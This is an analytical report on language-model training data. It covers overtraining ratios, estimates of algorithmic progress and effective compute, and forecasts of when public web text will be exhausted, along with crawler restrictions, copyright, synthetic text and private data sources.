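Developers train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal because small models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 8B had close to 100 times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters and Llama 3 70B about 10 times. For a fixed amount of compute, a ratio 10 times higher means only 3.2 times as many tokens, because the model is also 3.2 times smaller.

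The Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of when it is worthwhile to train a smaller model on more data. With the refitted constants, a compute-optimal model with 33 billion parameters and 660 billion training tokens would reach the same loss as Llama 3 8B with less than a fifth of the training compute. But running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token, so the larger model would need about four times as much compute to run. After about 12 trillion tokens of use, the compute saved by running the smaller model would equal the extra compute used to train it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day in 2024. At that rate, a model would reach 12 trillion tokens in about three months. These figures are approximate because Llama 3's training set is far larger than any in the experiments used to fit the formula.

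Overtraining makes training text grow faster than the square-root rule predicts only while the ratio of tokens to parameters keeps rising. If a developer moves from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter and stays there, its training text again grows with the square root of compute. The largest models also tend to be less overtrained, because the extra training compute costs the most at that scale.

The Qwen3 figure in the table probably overstates the overtraining. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 22 billion of its parameters per token, and the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from models that use all of theirs. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a forum discussion, suggests that the best ratio for a very sparse model might be 240 tokens per active parameter. By that standard, Kimi K2, with about 500, would be overtrained by a factor of 2 instead of 25. The figure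 of 240 is a rough extrapolation, but the choice of optimal ratio can change an overtraining estimate by a factor of ten.

### Effective compute

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If a new method needs half as much compute as the old one, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

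Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the gain from 231 models of 2012 to 2023 that other researchers or they themselves had tested on WikiText or the Penn Treebank. They started with the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of tokens D with an effective number that grows with the year of publication:

D_eff = D × e^(g × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication year, Y₀ a reference year and g the yearly rate of improvement. They treated parameters the same way, with a separate rate, and fitted both rates to the models' losses. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or a factor of 2.7, which other writers often round to 3.

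Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues combined the estimates from the ten best versions of their formula and put the total gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023 at about 22,000 times. The 8.4-month doubling time alone would give about 7,400 times. Physical compute grew about a million times over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion times. The researchers call this a stylised picture, since no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000 times.

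They also calculated how much each factor contributed to the improvement between particular pairs of models. Because the factors interact, they averaged each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, larger models accounted for 49 percent of the improvement, more text for 32 percent, more efficient use of text for 17 percent and more efficient use of parameters for 2 percent. The two text factors together accounted for about half.

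The division of efficiency gains between text and parameters is unreliable, however. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece by one of the researchers involved, says that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes led the method to attribute most of the gains to parameters instead. The method also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. The article cites Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could distort the result, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. A later calculation with updated data gave the same central estimate of 3 times a year but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 64.

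### The estimates of late 2025

Newer estimates use benchmark scores instead of loss, so they include some gains from post-training, the stages after pre-training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or solve problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of capability. Most benchmarks are too easy or too hard for most models, so no single benchmark covers many years. The researchers fitted one formula to 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks:

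score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (not dataset size), and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of the capability scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

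To separate the effect of compute from that of software, the researchers compared models within three Llama families. Meta used the same methods and data within each family, so the differences in capability should come from compute. On average, a tenfold increase in compute raised capability by about 0.39 units on the original scale. For comparison, GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. After subtracting the effect of compute, the researchers found that frontier capability rose by about 0.30 units a year, as much as a sixfold increase in compute would have added.

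By the same estimate, compute growth of 5 times a year adds about 0.27 units. Compute and software contribute about half each, and together they come close to the measured growth of 0.55 units a year. The estimate has no separate term for text, because the amount of text is part of compute and its quality is part of software. Meta trained the smallest and largest Llama 2 models on the same 2 trillion tokens, so comparing them shows the effect of more parameters on capability but not of more text. The result is sensitive to the choice of model family, and estimates of yearly software gains range from 1 to 50 times.

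*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation MIRI, measures how fast the least training compute used so far to reach each of several capability levels fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels is a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average is 57. The post calls this catch-up progress, since a developer repeating an earlier achievement has more published methods to use and more text from existing models to train on than a developer at the frontier.

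The results for individual levels run from about 2× to 30,000× a year. In the comments on MIRI's post, one critic argued that this wide range shows the method is unreliable, and that newer models may be better prepared for the benchmarks. The critic still agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up progress.

Experiments give a lower figure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer designs at several amounts of compute and found that the gains grow with scale. According to Epoch AI's article, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older recurrent network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the gain exceeds 20,000-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. This extrapolation extends the curve five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment, and the experiments did not test improvements in data or post-training.

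| Estimate | Basis | Gain a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 (95% interval) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores and compute | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.2 times | not given |
| MIRI, median | Least compute for a given score | 16 times | 2 to 30,000 across levels |
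| MIRI, overall judgement | This and earlier work | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | Review of the estimates | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Catch-up progress can be much faster than progress at the frontier, and a method that excludes post-training misses a large part of recent improvement. But even estimates of the same quantity have ranges wide enough to allow very different forecasts. Over four years, effective compute grows by a factor of 81 if it triples each year, and by a factor of 160,000 if it grows 20 times each year.

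### When better text counts as better algorithms

The FineWeb experiments show how a change of text alone can look like algorithmic progress. A model with 1.7 billion parameters needed 300 billion tokens of the Matrix web set (about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP), but only 38 billion of FineWeb-Edu (about 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP), to reach the same MMLU score. A forecaster who sees only the compute and the score would conclude that algorithms had become eight times more efficient, even though the network and the training program had not changed.

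If a forecaster counts an eightfold gain from better text as algorithmic progress and then counts it again as a separate data gain, the total comes to 64 instead of 8. The amount of text can also be double-counted. Suppose training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, text by 2.2 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Multiplying all three gives 33, but the growth in compute already includes the growth in text, so effective compute grows only by a factor of 15 a year. Some of the gain in algorithmic efficiency may also come from better text.

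The measured gain also depends on the test. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu predict ordinary web pages worse than models trained on FineWeb, so on that test, switching to FineWeb-Edu would look like a decline in algorithmic efficiency.

A comparison of two Alibaba models in MIRI's post shows how hard it is to separate the causes of progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, which implies that compute efficiency improved about 40-fold a year. However, Alibaba had also doubled the training text from 18 to 36 trillion tokens and added synthetic text, and the new model used only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The two models had been about equal before post-training, so better post-training probably explains much of the newer model's lead. MIRI counts all of this as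 algorithmic progress, which is reasonable for measuring how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls, but it does not show how much the text contributed.

Text written by other models also complicates the measurement. Epoch AI's article gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. The calculation shows a gain of over 30 times only because it leaves out the compute that Google used to train BERT. A developer who uses a large model to write training text for a small one gets a similar apparent gain.

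A decision to use more text can count as algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, and most of the rest to adopting DeepMind's recommended proportions of text and parameters instead of OpenAI's. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the change in proportions cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of frontier models. The additional tokens are therefore counted twice, first as growth in data and again, through the compute they saved, as algorithmic progress.

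Epoch AI's article argues that better data explains most of the efficiency gains usually credited to algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 resembles GPT-2 in much of its design, yet if efficiency had grown 10 times a year, it would have risen a millionfold in the nearly six years between them. Data companies and AI developers also spend billions of dollars producing training material. The author isn't fully convinced, because some studies try to exclude models trained on other models' output and still find very fast progress. The other main explanation is that a few inventions became more valuable as compute grew. A review of past work described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If that is right, algorithmic progress would slow without growth in compute, and forecasters can't extend the two trends separately.

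### Does corpus size still track capability?

Until about 2024, the amount of training text, parameter counts, compute and benchmark scores all rose together, so any of them would have tracked capability fairly well. Since then, the disclosed size of training sets has tracked capability less closely.

Training text grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Chinchilla in March 2022 to 15 trillion for Llama 3 in April 2024, or 3.2 times a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the capabilities index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 on this index in September 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. The largest disclosed text set grew from about 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 to 36 trillion by April 2025, then grew no further over the period. After April 2024, capability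 thus rose almost twice as fast as before, while the largest disclosed text sets grew less than half as fast.

The acceleration is fairly well supported. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of it in three of four measures. One was the time horizon published by the testing organisation METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The exact date is less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, but their method reported an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none.

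Reinforcement learning is the best-supported explanation for the acceleration. In this kind of post-training, a model attempts problems and a program adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Developers used the method to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI reports that the index's frontier has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The estimated break in April 2024 came five months before that first model, so either the estimated date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

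Reasoning at the time of use also improves scores without further training. According to a comment on MIRI's post, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 with reasoning and 41 without it on Artificial Analysis's index, an average of ten benchmarks. The pre-training text was the same in both cases, so a nine-point difference can arise without a larger corpus. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computation at the time of use, since the model had to be trained to benefit from it.

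Better data probably contributed to AI progress too. Controlled experiments show large gains from selecting training text, although no published experiment has measured how much this selection has contributed to progress at the frontier. Epoch AI's article argues that better data explains recent progress better than scale-dependent inventions do, because capability kept improving without much growth in training compute. Counts of pre-training tokens leave out the problems and practice environments used for reinforcement learning, which are also data.

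The main weakness of this comparison is that developers may have used larger training sets that they haven't disclosed. The index's frontier consists largely of models from OpenAI and Google, while the text totals come mostly from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The chip time for gpt-oss-120b suggests that OpenAI may have processed on the order of 100 trillion tokens to train it. If OpenAI's leading models used similar amounts, text may have grown much faster at the frontier than the disclosed totals suggest.

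The index may also miss some of the benefits of more text. Ho, Denain and colleagues say that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where reinforcement learning helps most. Scores on a test of rare facts would depend more on what the training text contained. There is therefore strong evidence that disclosed token counts no longer predict how fast the index rises, but weak evidence about how much additional text has contributed to models' abilities overall.

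### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's models became more capable in 2025 while their training compute fell. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was probably the first main GPT model trained with less compute than its predecessor. Earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before.

Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning techniques then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. As an illustration, it suggests that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, and that with the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would have given similar results. The saving varies by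 benchmark, and the estimate is based on limited data.

OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5 instead. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the high-quality post-training data to do so for such a large model, while competitors were pressing it to release something soon. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes the Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

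By the square-root rule, a tenth of the pre-training compute calls for about a third as much text. GPT-5 may still have had as much text as GPT-4.5, because OpenAI could have trained a much smaller model on the same amount. GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP to pre-train if the earlier trend had continued, according to Transformer. A compute-optimal run of that size needs 58 trillion tokens, more than any developer has disclosed.

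Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary. Post-training compute had been growing about tenfold every four months, and once it makes up a large part of the total, a developer can't increase it further without a much larger overall budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, though shortages of good pre-training data and of environments for reinforcement learning could be obstacles. The EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives only a range for the amount of text, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI also returned to larger training sets.

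### Data in capability forecasts

Some forecasts do not include data. Ho, Denain and colleagues project that frontier capability will keep growing by 0.55 units a year, reaching about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. Using the past relation between capability and METR's time horizon, they convert this to tasks that take a person about 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They warn that the forecast could be too high if compute grows more slowly and too low if AI systems do research, but they do not discuss a shortage of text. The same method applied in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress because it would not have accounted for reasoning models.

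Forecasts based on effective compute include text indirectly. They estimate how much compute some future capability would take with present methods, then reduce that requirement each year for algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* starts from a rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, taken from research on image recognition, and lets users adjust it for other fields. If the rate is wrong, the forecast can be wrong by many years. Epoch AI's article on software progress cites Ajeya Cotra's forecast of human-level AI, which originally had a median of around 2050. One critic thought this was more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated algorithmic progress.

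Past rates will also underestimate future progress if AI systems speed up research. Globaïa reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, although METR acknowledged that the public had to rely heavily on its judgement. If this is right, a forecaster would need to know how much of the extra progress comes from better training data and how much from better algorithms, because a shortage of good text would limit the two differently.

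Villalobos and colleagues treat text as a separate quantity, but forecast how much of it developers will use rather than what models will be able to do. They give equal weight to a continuation of the historical trend and a projection based on future compute. The two projections are similar until about 2030, after which the compute-based one grows more slowly. They also cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who estimated in 2023 that there was a 10 percent chance that a data shortage would stop AI systems from improving through scale.

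A forecaster could explicitly include text in a capability forecast by entering the numbers of tokens and parameters separately in a loss formula, with adjustments for text quality and repetition. The forecaster would then have to convert loss into performance on useful tasks, which is difficult even for models without reasoning. The developers of the most capable models also publish the least about their text, so the forecaster would have to guess the most important input.

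## Forecasts of when public text runs out

Villalobos and colleagues forecast that developers will be training language models on practically all the usable public text people have written by some point between 2026 and 2032, with a median date of 2028. They compared an estimate of how much text exists with a projection of how much developers will use. The largest training sets disclosed by late 2026 are well below that projection, so 2028 now looks early, unless the companies that keep their totals secret use far more text than the others.

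### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the public web by multiplying the number of pages by the bytes of plain text per page and the tokens per byte. They estimated the number of pages in Google's index from word frequencies. Suppose a word appears on 1 percent of the pages in RefinedWeb, and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it. If the word is equally common in Google's index, the index has about 250 billion pages. The researchers did this with 100 words, from very common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

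| Stock | Estimated tokens | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | About 75 billion web addresses |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion (95% interval 130 to 2,100) | Pages in Google's index |
| Whole web | 3,100 trillion | Also text that search engines cannot reach |

The figure for the indexed web is equivalent to about 2,000 tokens, or 8,000 bytes, per page. It depends heavily on Google's result counts, which the researchers took from a service for programmers that reports about twice as many results as Google's ordinary search page. They also found that the index had not grown steadily over the past decade, although the number of internet users had. New pages may roughly replace lost ones, since between 2 and 16 percent of web links stop working each year, or Google may be limiting the index to save money.

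The estimates for text outside the index are much rougher. The researchers estimated the text on one platform and divided it by the platform's share of web traffic, which assumes that every site has the same amount of text per visit. This method gives 3,000 trillion tokens when based on Facebook but only 140 trillion when based on Reddit.

Much of the indexed web is too poor to train on. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10 to 40 percent is usable, which leaves 51 to 204 trillion tokens. They say that training on the same text several times is equivalent to having two to five times as much of it. Using the geometric mean of each range, 20 percent and 3.2 times, gives an effective stock of about 320 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues give 300 trillion in one place, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and about 400 trillion in another.

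The usable share of public text depends on how strictly a developer filters it. A developer whose filters are as strict as those used for DCLM-Baseline has less text than the forecast assumes, but each token is more useful for training.

Educating Silicon's blog post *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (May 2024) gives a similar estimate of 60 to 160 trillion tokens for all high-quality web text, before any repetition. It estimates 21 trillion for every book ever written, 1 trillion for academic articles and less than 1 trillion for public code. The author marks these figures as guesses with question marks, but they suggest that even every book ever written would add only a modest amount to the text on the web.

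### How fast developers would use it

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways, one of which assumes that it keeps growing at the historical rate of 2.4 times a year. At that rate, demand would grow from the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3 in April 2024 to 400 trillion around the start of 2028.

The other projection starts from the compute that developers will be able to afford. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token and the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of C FLOP calls for D tokens:

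D = √(20C/6)

For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 13 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 41 trillion tokens. For a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, it gives about 400 trillion, the whole effective stock. The researchers expected training runs to reach that size in 2028. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* forecasts runs of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, with compute growing 4 to 5 times a year. At that rate, runs would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 2029.

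The final forecast averages the two projections' probabilities with equal weight. For example, if one projection gives a 60 percent chance that training sets will pass a certain size by 2028 and the other gives 40 percent, the final forecast gives 50 percent. It gives an 80 percent chance that developers will fully use the stock between 2026 and 2032.

Even a large error in the estimated stock of public text changes the forecast date by only a few years. If training sets grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, ten times as much text would last 2.6 years longer. The date depends more on the growth rate, especially if that rate changes.

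Overtraining brings the date forward. If developers use five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, they need about 2.2 (√5) times as much text for the same compute. The stock then runs out about a year earlier, at a training compute of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With 100 times the recommended ratio, it would have run out in 2025, but no disclosed training set came close to using the whole stock.

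### The earlier forecast for high-quality text

In the first version of the forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) gave a much earlier date. They expected developers to use up high-quality text in 2024 and the much larger stock of low-quality text, such as ordinary social media posts, between 2030 and 2050. Based on a poll of colleagues, they also gave a 20 percent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

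They counted text as high-quality if it had passed a test of usefulness, such as peer review for scientific papers or votes from readers for web pages. Books, papers, news and code made up about half of the text in the training sets they examined. Their estimate of the total stock of high-quality text was only 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens, because these sources are limited.

Meta passed that amount in April 2024 with Llama 3, almost exactly when the researchers had predicted. But they had underestimated the supply. By then, developers had learned to filter good text from ordinary web pages, so they did not run out.

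In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of the high-quality stock about fivefold, because the RefinedWeb experiments had shown that well-filtered web text could match hand-picked sources. They raised the effective stock by a further factor of two to five based on experiments with repeated data. They also assumed that training sets would grow faster, which partly offset the larger stock. At the 2022 rate of 1.7 times a year, training sets would grow from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens by about 2030.

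The two forecasts briefly circulated together. In April 2024, Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported that Stanford's AI Index, citing Epoch AI's old projection, warned of a shortage within months. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, already expected public text to last another five or six years.

### Websites that block AI crawlers

Since 2023, many website owners have used robots.txt files to ask AI developers' crawlers to stay away. Longpre and colleagues (2024) checked for these restrictions on the websites in three training corpora. According to *terms.txt* (2026), they found almost none in April 2023, but a year later the restrictions covered over 5 percent of the tokens, and over a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) reports that the same study found restrictive rules on 26.5 percent of the 2,000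 sites that supplied the most tokens, but on only 3.4 percent of a random sample of sites.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6 percent of the million most popular sites, and 25.2 percent of the top thousand, fully blocked OpenAI's GPTBot in August and September 2025. Of the million sites, 9.5 percent blocked Common Crawl's crawler, which also reduces the supply of text for developers who use Common Crawl's data instead of crawling the web themselves. Only 4 percent blocked Google's search crawler.

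These restrictions barely affect the forecast date. At a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, losing 5 percent of the stock brings the date forward by about three weeks, and losing a quarter brings it forward by four months. The restrictions may affect quality more. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. In May 2025, 60 percent of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. A developer who obeys every request would therefore lose a larger share of reputable news than of misinformation.

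The effect of robots.txt restrictions on training sets is uncertain. A robots.txt file is only a request, and it doesn't remove pages from older crawls that developers already have. According to *terms.txt*, the file also can't state a price or verify a crawler's identity, and some companies use the same crawler for search and training. A site owner who blocks such a crawler may disappear from search results.

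Not all of these requests reflect a deliberate choice. *Who sets the consent signal?* cites an estimate that content management systems or search optimisation tools generate at least 10 percent of robots.txt files. If a large website platform changed its default settings, the supply of text could change without individual site owners doing anything.

### Copyright and licensed text

Copyright could reduce the supply much more than crawler restrictions could, because it protects most web pages and recent books. In June 2025, two American judges ruled on AI companies' use of books, though neither ruling binds other courts. In Bartz v. Anthropic, one judge held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In Kadrey v. Meta, the other judge ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little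 evidence of harm to the market for their books, but he warned that other authors might win.

Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. If a book averages 100,000 words, that is 3 cents a word, comparable to the BNC's budget of at least a penny a word. A trillion words would cost $30 billion at that price. The settlement compensated for past copying, though, and a company buying licences in bulk could expect to pay less.

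Openly licensed text is far scarcer than web text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection of 8 terabytes from 30 sources, or about 2 trillion tokens at four bytes each. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size. Developers could therefore build a competent small model from such text alone, but Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as the collection contains. If courts or lawmakers restricted developers to openly licensed text, those training at Qwen3's scale would run out immediately.

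### Machine-written pages

The web is still growing, but models now write some of the new text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that nearly a quarter of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. At the later rate, half of all crawlable pages would contain such text by late 2029.

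Excluding every page of this kind would bring the forecast date forward by about four months, by the same calculation as for blocked sites. The loss of human text is smaller, because the estimate includes pages that people wrote and a model only edited. Developers can still use crawls from before 2023, which are almost free of machine-written text. But they need newer pages for recent events, and human-written text is becoming harder to find on those pages.

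### Private text, images and video

The largest untapped sources of text are private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social platforms and messaging services each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion). Using all of this text along with the indexed web would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They consider such use unlikely because it would seriously violate users' privacy and no single company holds all the messages.

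Paying people to write more is not a realistic alternative. The same researchers calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Images and video could add much more data, but estimates depend on how many text tokens an image is worth. Villalobos and colleagues assumed 30, between a low estimate of three and the hundreds that image-reading models often use. They put all online video at about a quadrillion tokens and concluded that it would not prevent a shortage. That total seems to be too low by a factor of three because of an arithmetic error. The paper gives 100 trillion tokens for ten years of YouTube uploads, but a trillion seconds of video a year at 30 tokens a second comes to 300 trillion over ten years.

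Later estimates are higher but very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the data available by 2030, including images, video and audio, will be equivalent to 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. *AI in 2030* says that these other media might increase the public stock tenfold or more. Neither figure shows how much a model would learn about language from video. Epoch AI's research list *AI scaling*, updated in November 2026, features recent work on chips, data centres and spending but no newer estimate of the stock of text.

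### The forecast compared with disclosures up to late 2026

The historical projection was accurate for the first year. At a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens become 36 trillion, the figure Alibaba reported for Qwen3 in April 2025. The disclosed record has not risen since, and by the autumn of 2026 it was little more than a quarter of the projected size.

The weakest assumption is probably that developers use all their training compute for pre-training. Since late 2024, they have put much more of it into reinforcement learning, which uses little human text. *AI in 2030* cites DeepSeek's R1 model, whose reasoning training started from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and produced trillions of tokens of model output. Under the compute-based formula, a run needs 29 percent less text if half of its compute goes to post-training, and 68 percent less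 if nine tenths does.

Villalobos and colleagues also underestimated the benefits of choosing text carefully. They wrote that data selection was not very promising because its gains were modest, and compared one gain to having 20 percent more text. The DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu experiments, published soon afterwards, suggested sevenfold or eightfold gains on a test of knowledge. Selection shrinks the stock of text, but it can also reduce the amount a developer needs, and the forecast does not include that reduction.

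Disclosed totals also overstate the use of public human text, because many include synthetic text or repeated pages. Even with that text counted, no disclosed training set is as large as a third of the effective stock, so these totals do not support the suggestion in *AI in 2030* that developers could exhaust public text before 2027.

Nobody outside the companies can judge the forecast for closed models. The best clue is still OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI's compute figure implies was trained on about 150 trillion tokens. That estimate is uncertain. It counts repeated text, but so does the effective stock. The table shows when the largest training run would reach stocks of different sizes, assuming that the stock stays fixed.

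| Starting point | Growth a year | 100 trillion tokens | 300 trillion tokens | 1,000 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 trillion in late 2026 (disclosed record) | 1.4 times | 2029 | 2033 | 2036 |
| 36 trillion in late 2026 (disclosed record) | 2.4 times | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 150 trillion in August 2025 (gpt-oss-120b, estimated) | 1.4 times | already passed | 2027 | 2031 |
| 150 trillion in August 2025 (gpt-oss-120b, estimated) | 2.4 times | already passed | 2026 | 2027 |

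Public text could still run out in 2028, the original median forecast. If the disclosed totals are representative, this would require training sets to grow rapidly again and the stock of public text to be at the low end of the estimated range. If OpenAI's leading models use as much text as gpt-oss-120b appears to have used, text could run out before 2028.

### What developers expect

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said in January 2025 that AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in 2024, according to SAP's *GenAI running on empty*. The disclosed totals do not support this, since the largest text set that year had 18 trillion tokens. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the more moderate claim in a December 2024 talk that pre-training in its current form would end because there is only one internet.

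OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less concerned about quantity. In PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (June 2024), he emphasised data quality and said that OpenAI had experimented with synthetic text, though he doubted that training on enormous amounts of it would be the best method. Dario Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10 percent risk also implies that he expected developers to find a way around a shortage.

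After new text runs out, developers could still improve models by enlarging them while keeping the amount of training text fixed, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. They estimate that this could sustain progress for three to six more years, at a declining rate. By the Chinchilla formula, a model of unlimited size trained on 300 trillion tokens would match a compute-optimal model trained on about seven times as much text with about 50 times the compute. Reaching most of that gain would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, and the resulting models would be very expensive to run.
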